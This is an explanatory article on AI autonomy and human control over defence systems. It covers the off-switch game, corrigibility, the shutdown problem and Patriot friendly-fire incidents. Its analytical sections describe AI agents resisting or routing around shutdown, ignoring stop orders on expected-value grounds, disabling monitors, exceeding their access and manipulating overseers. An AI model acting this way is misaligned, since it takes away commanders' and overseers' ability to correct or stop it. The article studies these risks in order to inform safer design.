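# AI autonomy and human control when defence systems are at stake

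## What autonomy, capability and control mean

Armed forces, governments and companies are using AI systems for tasks without a person approving each step. They also want assurance that no such system will end up running weapons, military networks or nuclear command. Computer scientists, lawyers and military planners all study whether people can trust AI systems to act alone and still prevent this, but they often use the words "autonomy" and "control" to mean different things.

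There is official demand for autonomy. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it two months later, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). But people still do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) pointed out in July 2026.

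### Four properties that vary separately

Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, measure it by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They sketch how a developer could build one example agent at each of these five levels to handle the same request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. At the lowest level the user directs the planning and approves actions, while at the highest the user watches and can do little except trigger an emergency stop. They call autonomy a design decision because the underlying model is the same at every level.

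Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone permits it. Researchers often conflate it with autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a system that scores well looks autonomous even if its developer requires it to stop and ask for permission at every step. The two properties are still related, because a system cannot usefully work alone on a task it cannot do.

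Authority is what people permit a system to do, by order, law, contract or setting. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil compare it to an employee who can do a job alone but must get a signature first. Capability sets a ceiling, and managers choose a level of permitted autonomy at or below it. A very capable system may only give advice, while a weaker one may act freely within a narrow task. The managers' choice depends heavily on whether people can undo an action. People can undo a coding agent's changes if it saves them to a version-control archive, but they cannot undo the commands an agent sends to a chemical plant or, in defence, a missile launch.

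Access means the networks, tools, data and weapons that a system connects to. It is distinct from authority, which is only a rule about what the system may do. Suppose an agent has orders to read a network's log files, and the password it uses for this also opens the network's settings. Its access is wider than its authority, so it could still get into the settings if it misinterpreted its orders or an intruder gave it false ones.

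A system's autonomy and capability can differ widely. *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming, 2025) describes the Mark 24 "Fido", a torpedo that the United States first used against German U-boats in 1943 and that homed in on its target using microphones. Fido was highly autonomous because it needed no steering after release, but it could do little besides follow a sound. A chatbot without tools can do a wider range of tasks but has little autonomy. It might explain how a radar network works or draft a plan of attack, but a person must read the text and act on it before it has any effect. Bad advice can still lead to harm through that person's decisions.

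The remaining machine is an AI agent with network credentials. An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a language model, that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email, managed files and ran shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. The paper places them only at the third of six levels of autonomy, because they carried out sub-tasks alone but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. This combination is risky in an agent with an administrator's login.

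| System | Autonomy | Capability | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | High after release | Narrow | One warhead, one patch of sea | To attack what it finds there |
| Chatbot without tools | Almost none | Broad | The conversation | To answer |
| AI agent with network credentials | High | Broad | Whatever the credentials open | Whatever its instructions allow, possibly far less than it can reach |

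### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's position in terms of a loop, the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can do either once the action has begun.

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has categories that roughly match. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The broadest category, the autonomous weapon system, covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version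 had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", and also that the new text defines an operator as a person.

Fido's classification depends on how the crew used it. The directive counts "fire and forget" homing munitions as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the target an operator chose. On that reading, a crew that spotted a particular U-boat and dropped the torpedo beside it would be in the loop, but a crew that dropped it into a stretch of sea where some submarine might pass would be out of the loop. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that many existing weapons also fit several of the American definitions, depending on their mode of operation. Its example is C-RAM, a system for shooting down incoming rockets and mortar shells.

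In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* treats this standard as close to general artificial intelligence, and no torpedo would meet it. The predominant definition today resembles the American one and, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) observes, includes ordinary equipment that armies have had for decades. So a count of "autonomous weapons in service" could be zero or in the thousands for the same hardware, depending on the definition. It is safer to treat the loop as a description of how people are using a machine at a given moment.

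### Being given control and taking it

Critical defence infrastructure means the systems a state relies on to defend itself:

- nuclear command, meaning the people, procedures and links that carry a decision to use nuclear weapons
- early warning, meaning the satellites and radars that detect an attack
- air defence
- military networks, which carry orders, intelligence and targeting data
- the power and communications that serve all of these, much of which also serves civilians

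Most items on this list are not weapons, so rules for autonomous weapons do not cover many of them. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. An AI agent that administers a military network therefore falls outside the directive, even though a mistake by the agent could leave an air-defence crew with blank screens.

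People can give a system control of defence infrastructure. An officer who switches an air-defence battery to automatic fire, for example, gives the machine control of engagements while that mode is on. The decision may be foolish, but a person made it, and people can question it, reverse it or answer for it in court. A system can also take control by exceeding its authority, for example by using credentials that nobody meant it to use, disabling a monitor or continuing after an order to stop. No person decided to give it that control, so rules about who may approve what are little help, and protection has to come from the system's design and the security of everything around it.

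Some cases fall between the two. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), which proposes a set of controls for military AI agents, describes an agent that makes a long series of small moves, each of them authorised, that together cross a point of no return. Nobody authorised that outcome, but the agent broke no rule. The damage also varies in severity. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses a scale that runs from a "deviation", which people can contain easily, through severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain, to a loss that is both extreme and permanent. An agent that deletes the wrong files is much lower on this scale than one that holds on to a command network.

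### Two literatures that began to meet

Most writing on autonomous weapons is about weapons like the torpedo. Engineers built the early systems for narrow situations, to respond to signals such as the radio emissions of a specific target. Lawyers worry that such a weapon will hit the wrong target, that it may be unable to tell a soldier from a civilian, and that it may be unclear who answers for the deaths. Nehal Bhuta, a professor of international law at the University of Edinburgh, told Fleming that responsibility for a biased targeting system would lie somewhere between the developer and the officials who authorised its use, and could become so diffuse that nobody can identify the person to blame. In response, many states want a standard of meaningful human control, under which people understand, direct and answer for each use of force.

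Writing on capability control is about a very different machine, one at least as able as the people supervising it. Capability control means making an AI system safer by limiting what it can do or reach, for instance by running it on an isolated computer or fitting an off-switch. The other approach, alignment, means making the system aim at what its designers or users intend. The worry in this writing is that nobody will be able to stop the machine, and whom to blame afterwards gets much less attention.

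In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote about human control of weapons, and Nate Soares and colleagues wrote about corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting. Sahoo cites both papers and criticises both traditions for treating control as something a system either has or lacks. He joins the two traditions because, he writes, the AI systems now entering military service are agents built on language models, which can fail in ways older automation could not. Unlike a drone that flies between fixed points, an agent can misinterpret an instruction, or acknowledge a correction and then plan around it. In his example, a commander tells eight surveillance drones to ignore a false target planted by an enemy, and one drone confirms the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Sahoo invented the episode to illustrate his proposal, so it shows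 what the failure would look like but not how often it would happen. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that military AI will probably have the same weaknesses as any other AI.

The most careful attempt at a common vocabulary came in July 2026. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, found that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely establish what control is. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, ones that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Four things have to hold:

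- People can keep setting goals, and change them.
- A working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening connects them to events.
- They have what cyberneticists call requisite variety, meaning enough capacity, speed and reach to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the parts agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

This is quite different from the traditional military definition the paper also records, in which control is a commander's authority over the activities of subordinate organisations. An air-defence commander could keep all of that authority and still lose control as Chin and colleagues define it, because the radar picture is false or the missiles arrive faster than anyone can respond. Conversely, a crew can no longer direct a homing torpedo once they release it, but they have control if it reliably does what they wanted. On this account, control always belongs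 to a particular person or group at a particular level, so an operator may lose it while the general staff keeps it.

The definition also allows for people losing control without a machine gaining it. In one of the paper's examples, AI agents inadvertently shut down Amazon cloud services while working on the code, and no machine gained control as a result. The same definition covers autonomous weapons that kill combatants, leaders who rely on AI recommendations when deciding whether to use force, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so it is useful for reading the two literatures together. But it is broad enough that a company that overestimates its coding assistant has also lost some control. The narrower idea of a system taking control is therefore still needed to describe the military fears.

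Two works give reasons for caution in applying conclusions about one kind of AI system to another. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out that "military AI" covers intelligence software, logistics tools, swarms and office programs, and that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. Evidence about a missile battery may have little bearing on a language-model agent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of the loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but concludes that regulators should fund more research rather than drop the subject.

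*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) states that people can give a system more autonomy only by directing and overseeing it less often or less firmly. Many writers on AI safety also claim that a system capable enough to defend a country alone would be able to get around the limits on it, and that limits tight enough to hold would remove the reason for using it.

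## The off-switch game and the case that capable agents resist limits

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people could lose control of a machine simply because it was faster than they were. He was answering the popular belief that people can always interrupt a machine because they built it. He thought people might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished, when criticism no longer helps, much as a driver with working brakes can still hit a wall if they see it too late.

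On this view, an off-switch is not enough, because someone also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared operators to patients with ataxia, who have healthy muscles but fall over because they cannot sense their body's position. He thought learning machines might one day decide when to press the button in a "push-button war". Designers would have to train them on war games, since they could not use real wars of that kind. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win by those rules at the cost of the country's survival.

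Wiener also thought that intelligence and obedience conflict. Roman slave owners wanted slaves who were both clever and obedient, but he supposed that many clever Greek slaves had ended up directing their masters. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. The comparison with slaves is only an analogy, and later writers have tried to work out whether it holds for machines.

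### Four kinds of capability control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described four ways to restrict what an advanced AI system can do:

- Confinement, or "boxing": operators keep the system where it cannot cause harm, for example on a computer with no network connection.
- Incentives: they arrange its surroundings so that harmful behaviour would work against its own goals.
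- Deliberate limitation, or "stunting": designers reduce the system's internal abilities, for example by withholding data or computing power.
- Tripwires: automatic monitors detect an attempt to get past the limits and react, for example by cutting the power.

Isolation, limits on information, tripwires and incentives all have drawbacks as ways to control an AI system. Suppose a system plans a country's air defence. On an isolated computer, it would get no live radar data. If its designers withheld all information about the country's own networks, it would plan badly when those networks failed. A tripwire that disconnected it at any sign of trouble would leave the country undefended after a false alarm. Incentives are less of a hindrance, but they work only if the designers know what the system is trying to achieve.

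The EA Forum's entry on capability control contrasts it with motivation selection, Bostrom's term for roughly what other writers call alignment. Bostrom treats capability control as a supplement to alignment because a more capable system is also better at finding flaws in its restraints. According to a summary of his argument from IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, people would have to set up either kind of control before the system far surpassed them, because afterwards it might have a decisive advantage.

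*Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to buy time, because they do not let anyone safely use the system's full capacity and somebody less careful may build an unrestricted one. The post acknowledges that this could be too pessimistic. Armed forces face a harder problem than most users, because a general staff that restricts its own system cannot count on the enemy to do the same.

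### Why usefulness and control might conflict

One argument for a conflict is that the skills that make an agent useful are general. Suppose a navy wants an agent to find security holes in an enemy's command network. The agent has to read unfamiliar code, make a plan and change the plan when a step fails. These skills aren't specific to the enemy, and the navy's own network may run similar software, so an agent that can break into one can probably break into the other. Similarly, an agent that can write convincing false orders to confuse enemy officers can also write them to officers on its own side. Designers therefore cannot remove the ability to attack friendly systems without removing much of the ability to attack hostile ones.

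This is a good argument about capability, but it does not show that the agent will use its skills on the wrong target. A locksmith can open every door in the street but normally opens only the customers' doors. The navy can also give the agent no route to friendly networks, though this is much harder if the agent has to work inside those networks to defend them. So stunting is a poor method for agents with broad jobs, and their operators have to rely on restricted access, monitoring and alignment.

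Another argument is that an agent's goal can give it a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no drive to survive. This argument comes from the computer scientists Steve Omohundro and Stuart Russell. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only aim is to deliver coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives this as the usual answer to the view that machines will never resist being switched off because they have no drive to survive unless someone programs one into them. It cites a 2015 article on the views of Facebook's artificial intelligence expert for that position.

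### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this dispute into a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to the human, where U may be negative. It has three options:

1. It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U.
2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

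The robot's only aim is to get the best result for the human. The human knows U, the value to them of the robot's proposed action, but the robot is uncertain about it. If the human always chooses correctly, deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Acting at once yields U in both cases and switching off yields 0, so neither can do better than deferring. Deferring is strictly better than both when the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. The robot keeps its off-switch because the human's choice gives it information about what the human wants.

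Suppose, for example, that a machine guarding a military network detects what looks like an intruder in one part of it and proposes to cut that part off. The action is worth +10 if there is an intruder and -20 if there is none, because the machine will then have cut off a working command post. The machine estimates the chance of an intruder at 0.8.

- Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 20 = 4.
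- Switching off yields 0.
- Deferring to a perfect judge yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Now suppose that the human errs at a rate e, forbidding good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. Deferring then yields 0.8 × 10 × (1 - e) - 0.2 × 20 × e, which comes to 8 - 12e. This is more than 4 only if e is below 1/3. A machine that is surer of itself will tolerate far less error:

| | Machine 80% sure | Machine 99% sure |
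|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | 9.7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 8 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a judge who errs at rate e | 8 - 12e | 9.9 - 10.1e |
| Deferring beats acting if | e is below 33% | e is below about 2% |

When the machine is almost certain, the human has little to correct, and each mistaken veto blocks a good action. Suppose the supervisor errs 10% of the time and orders the 99% machine to stop. False alarms that the supervisor catches make up 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% of all cases, and mistaken vetoes make up 0.99 × 0.1 = 9.9%. By the machine's estimate, the order is eleven times more likely to be a mistake than a correction. Carrying on still has an expected value of about +7.5, so a machine that only maximises expected value would ignore the order.

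Time pressure makes this worse, because a supervisor who has a few seconds to decide and guesses at random is wrong half the time. For the 80% machine, deferring at that error rate is worth only 2, so it too does better by acting alone. In the game, then, the machine has a reason to bypass Wiener's slow human.

The human in the original paper is a little more realistic, and errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that the human allows an action is 1 / (1 + exp(-U/β)), where β measures how unreliable the human is. At β = 0 the human never errs, and as β grows the choice approaches a coin toss. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, its incentive to defer is

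σ² × S - |μ| × C

μ is the machine's best estimate of U, and σ² is the variance of its beliefs about U, which measures its uncertainty. S is the average rate at which the chance of permission rises with U. C is the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in the human's choice, and it shrinks to zero as the machine becomes certain. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if the switch went off at random.

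Later work relaxed the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that if the human is fallible, a robot will keep its off-switch only if it is uncertain. It advises designers not to build AI systems on machine-learning models that leave out uncertainty.

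Bypassing the human is sometimes better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch off the car. If the machine really is right 99% of the time, the human gets better results on average by letting it act. The danger is that the machine may be overconfident. Suppose the network guard estimates that it is right 99% of the time but is actually right 80% of the time, and its supervisor errs 10% of the time. It will act alone and achieve an average payoff of 4, when deferring would have achieved 6.8.

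Designers could make a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less valuable to its user, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. An overconfident robot, however, is hard to correct. The researchers expect that giving robots an incentive to accept oversight will be harder as decisions become more complex. This is a serious difficulty for military uses, because armed forces want autonomy most where decisions are complex and supervisors are hurried.

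### Corrigibility, and machines with faulty goals

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already asked for something more demanding: a system that accepts correction even when it has reasons to resist. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions for corrigibility:

- The system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
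- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break.
- It preserves their ability to correct it as it changes.

A machine in the off-switch game meets the first condition only while it calculates that deferring is the better choice. Soares and colleagues wanted this behaviour to be more reliable, so they looked for a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, that would produce it. None of their candidates met all the requirements. Their abstract, reproduced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement *New paper* (2014), calls the problem "wide-open". According to *The Off-Switch Game*, the best they could do was make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

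Armstrong (2010) introduced the idea of indifference in *Utility indifference*. He imagined a guard in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. To defeat this safeguard, a very intelligent AI would only have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. He proposed compensating the AI for shutdown with exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected, so that it would gain nothing by resisting. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists two other approaches. Designers can build an agent that plans as if shutdown will never happen, or rely on uncertainty, as the off-switch game does.

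*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tested the off-switch game's reliance on uncertainty. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a general framework in which a machine learns what a human wants from what the human does. In Carey's example, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either +2 or -50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. The machine is rightly uncertain about those preferences, but in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either +2 or +54.

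A machine with the sign error takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because it calculates that the risky action is better in every case. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The other 95% of cases gain at most 2 each, so the human loses on average. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it. Although the machine is uncertain about the human's preferences, it treats its wrong formula as certain, so it learns nothing useful from the human's protests.

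Hard-coding the machine to shut down on command fixes this, and the human can then expect 0.9 per game. But if the machine can plan a route that avoids the situations in which the command works, the loss returns. Carey tried two repairs:

- A large reward for shutting down makes every machine shut down, including the sound ones, so nobody gets any work out of them.
- Compensation on Armstrong's principle works if avoiding the button costs the machine a little. It fails if avoiding the button brings even a trivial gain, for instance because the machine can reuse the button's parts.

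A designer could also tell the machine to defer to the human whenever it is indifferent. With exact compensation, though, it would be indifferent almost all the time and would have to ask about almost everything. Carey remarks in a footnote that this "undermines the motivation for giving the AI system autonomy in the first place". Few passages in the formal literature state the conflict between autonomy and control as directly. However, the remark applies to one method of building an obedient machine, and Carey leaves open whether a better version exists.

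He concludes that the off-switch should not depend on the machine having correct beliefs and goals, because people need it most when everything else has gone wrong. He would prefer a shutdown mechanism that needs only one small, verified module to work. A separate circuit that cuts power to a launcher would be one example. A capable agent could still plan around the circuit, but engineers could check it far more easily than the agent's values.

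Two other papers also find limits on when an agent will defer to humans. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should, but the proof requires, among other conditions, that the human never requests shutdown needlessly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an uncertain agent might still not defer: it might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

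### When the machine knows more than its supervisor

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. Military supervisors often don't, because an agent may be processing thousands of sensor reports while an officer sees a summary. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the machine different information but keeps everything else favourable, with a perfectly rational human, a shared goal and no penalty for asking.

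Their example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The machine has code that suits only one version, and only the machine knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and switching the machine off always gives a payoff of 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5, the computer crashes |
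| Version 2.0 | -1, nothing happens | +5 |

If the machine always defers, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average of +3 and -5 is negative, so the human says no. On version 2.0 the average of -1 and +5 is positive, so the human says yes. The expected payoff is 1. The pair do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking, since the worst result is a harmless failure, and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer that any request concerns modern code. This raises the expected payoff to 7/4, so the best machine for this human sometimes acts without asking.

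Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the machine less, can make the best machine defer less often. Adding a limited channel of communication can have the same effect. One might expect a better-informed supervisor to receive more deference, since a player who knows everything the other knows can safely take all the decisions. The extra information never lowers the human's average payoff, but a commander who measures control by how often the machine asks would see control fall.

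*The Veto Variable* (2026) points to another weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted. In the basic game, the human's decision is the only evidence about U. A machine with other sources of that evidence, such as an agent connected to every intelligence database a ministry owns, might prefer to disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide.

### Can designers make an agent that accepts shutdown?

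Elliott Thornley's paper *The shutdown problem* (2024) describes the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about how hard this is. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that the theorems support fears of catastrophe, explains one of them. An agent that can influence whether the button is pressed will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. It has no reason to interfere only if it is exactly indifferent between the two.

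*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar negative result for a broad class of agents that simply maximise expected reward. In its model, an agent receives zero reward forever after shutdown, and its reward function assigns positive reward to some states that people regard as catastrophic.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks. A request is also evidence that something is wrong, as the network example shows. The 99% machine ignored a stop order because it expected to lose only 20 if the order was right. If the possible loss is 1,000, the same order from the same fallible supervisor makes carrying on worth about -74, so the machine should obey even though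 it still thinks the order is probably a mistake.

That is a strong reply if the machine correctly estimates how bad the disaster would be. Carey's faulty machine does not, because a sign error makes it rate the disaster as a good outcome. Thorstad accepts that somebody could defend such assumptions, but he thinks that advocates of the shutdown problem have not done so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) helps explain why the two kinds of result seem to disagree. The usual statements of the shutdown problem leave out the option of deferring to the human, which produces the good outcome in the off-switch game.

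Thornley's own remedy is to give the agent incomplete preferences. The agent has preferences between two futures only if they are equally long, so it never prefers a longer run to a shorter one. Thornley and others have trained small agents this way in grid-like video games where the agent collects coins, and the agents learned the behaviour almost perfectly. Thorstad objects to what such an agent gives up. In one of his examples, an agent has two moves but can press a button to gain three more and reach extra coins. An ordinary agent presses it, but the trained agent does so only about half the time, however many coins it loses by not pressing.

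Defence raises a further problem because an enemy will also try to switch the system off. An agent that is neutral about how long it runs has no reason to prevent that, so a military version would need some way to resist an attacker's shutdown and accept a commander's. If it can tell them apart only by judgement, a mistake could make it resist its commander. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, go further and propose agents whose goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would switch itself off if it escaped human control, which makes the goal a kind of tripwire. The known difficulty is that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, and few commanders would want an air-defence system with that incentive.

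### The limits of the power-seeking theorems

In the most ambitious formal argument, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to show that agents with most goals would seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the theorems and their limits. Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on, averaged over the goals it might have. They then prove that situations with more reachable futures give at least as much power for most goals. They define "most" by taking any assignment of rewards to situations, shuffling which reward goes with which situation, and counting how many of the shuffles favour each choice.

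Shutdown scores low in this count because an agent that is off can't reach any other state. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any one of four states, one of which is "off", and each state has a different reward. "Off" has the highest reward in a quarter of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states. With a hundred states, the share falls to one in a hundred.

Thorstad raises three objections. The first is that the theorems concern keeping options open, which covers avoiding shutdown at most. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense, but they give little argument for this. An agent could keep its options open so that it is in a good position to save whales, for example, which need not harm anyone else.

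Second, the result is easy to reverse. Designers could replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, such as states in which it counts sheep. By the same counting method, most agents would choose to enter the network. Either that is believable and the danger is easy to solve, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

The third objection is that an agent's goals come from training, not from a random draw, so shuffling them does not show how the agent will behave. He criticises a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar on similar grounds. They assume that training places no constraint on behaviour in new situations, but a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one.

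These objections give the sceptics a better reply than the claim that AI has no drive to survive. An agent may well have a reason to avoid shutdown but stronger reasons to accept it, just as most people have some reason to rob a bank but stronger reasons not to. Some current models have avoided shutdown in experiments to finish a task, although Thorstad reports that clearer instructions mostly or entirely stopped this.

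Thorstad's standard of proof suits the question of whether AI threatens human existence, but a defence ministry has to worry about much smaller failures. An agent that locked operators out of an air-defence network for ten minutes during a crisis could do terrible harm without seeking power over anyone. Thorstad's arguments don't make such a failure unlikely, though they do show that nobody has proved it likely. The off-switch game is more useful for assessing this risk because it ties it to things engineers can try to measure: how well the machine's confidence matches its record, how often its supervisors err, and which of them has better information.

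The dispute over goals also does not affect Wiener's first worry. A missile battery does not plan beyond its current target or act to stay switched on, but it can still fire before its crew understands what is on the radar.

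## Patriot and Aegis, where people supervise fast machines

The US Army has used the Patriot air defence system since January 1984 to protect troops and bases from missiles and aircraft. The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job for ships. Both can launch a missile without anyone approving the shot, and crews of both have shot down aircraft by mistake. These accidents show how speed can weaken human control.

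Speed is also the main argument for automating air defence. If a missile arrives before a person can identify it and order a launch, a defence that depends on that order will fail. The crew can set up the machine beforehand and watch it work, but must rely on it to fire.

### From radar contact to launch

An engagement has five steps in either system:

1. The radar detects an object, and the computer opens a "track", a running record of the object's position, course and speed.
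2. The computer or an operator labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile. The label depends on speed, location, electronic emissions and the reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a working transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically.
3. The computer ranks the threats, and the crew considers the rules of engagement and anything it has heard from other units.
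4. The crew or the computer launches a missile.
5. The missile flies to the target. The crew can still abort it on the way.

The crew's part in steps 2 and 4 depends on the mode. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the two systems' settings, which correspond closely:

| Patriot mode | Nearest Aegis setting | What the machine does | What the crew does |
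|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Tracks objects | Labels each track |
| Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | Tracks and labels objects | Can check the labels |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM | Identifies the threats | Must order each launch |
| Automatic engagement | Auto-Special | Launches at any track that meets set criteria | Can halt the engagement |

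A person is in the loop in semi-automatic engagement and on the loop in automatic engagement, an arrangement the Pentagon's directive calls operator-supervised. The time available to decide varies with the target. A Patriot crew in 2003 had about one minute to decide whether a British jet was a missile, and the captain of an Aegis cruiser in 1988 had less than five minutes to decide about an airliner. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for a person to take part directly, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had by then worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years.

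Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of other aircraft. Hawley describes Patriot's rules for classifying targets as "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army's first instructions told crews not to use automatic mode, but in the 1991 war against Iraq, crews needed it to engage Scud ballistic missiles. The Army came out of the war very confident in the mode, and by 2002 its guidance made automatic engagement the default. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished paper ten years earlier.

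### Three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq

Patriot's job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged it a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents.

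On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, got no reply, and fired. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command concluded the Patriot crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

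Most of the causes were in place before the minute the crew had to decide. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, so a descending jet fit the criteria. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture that might have shown them the aircraft was friendly. The Army had also trained them to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's flight path changed.

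The Patriot crew's approval was a weak check because they had almost no information that the computer lacked. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues more generally that human oversight of military AI may be illusory if people rely on the same inputs as the machine.

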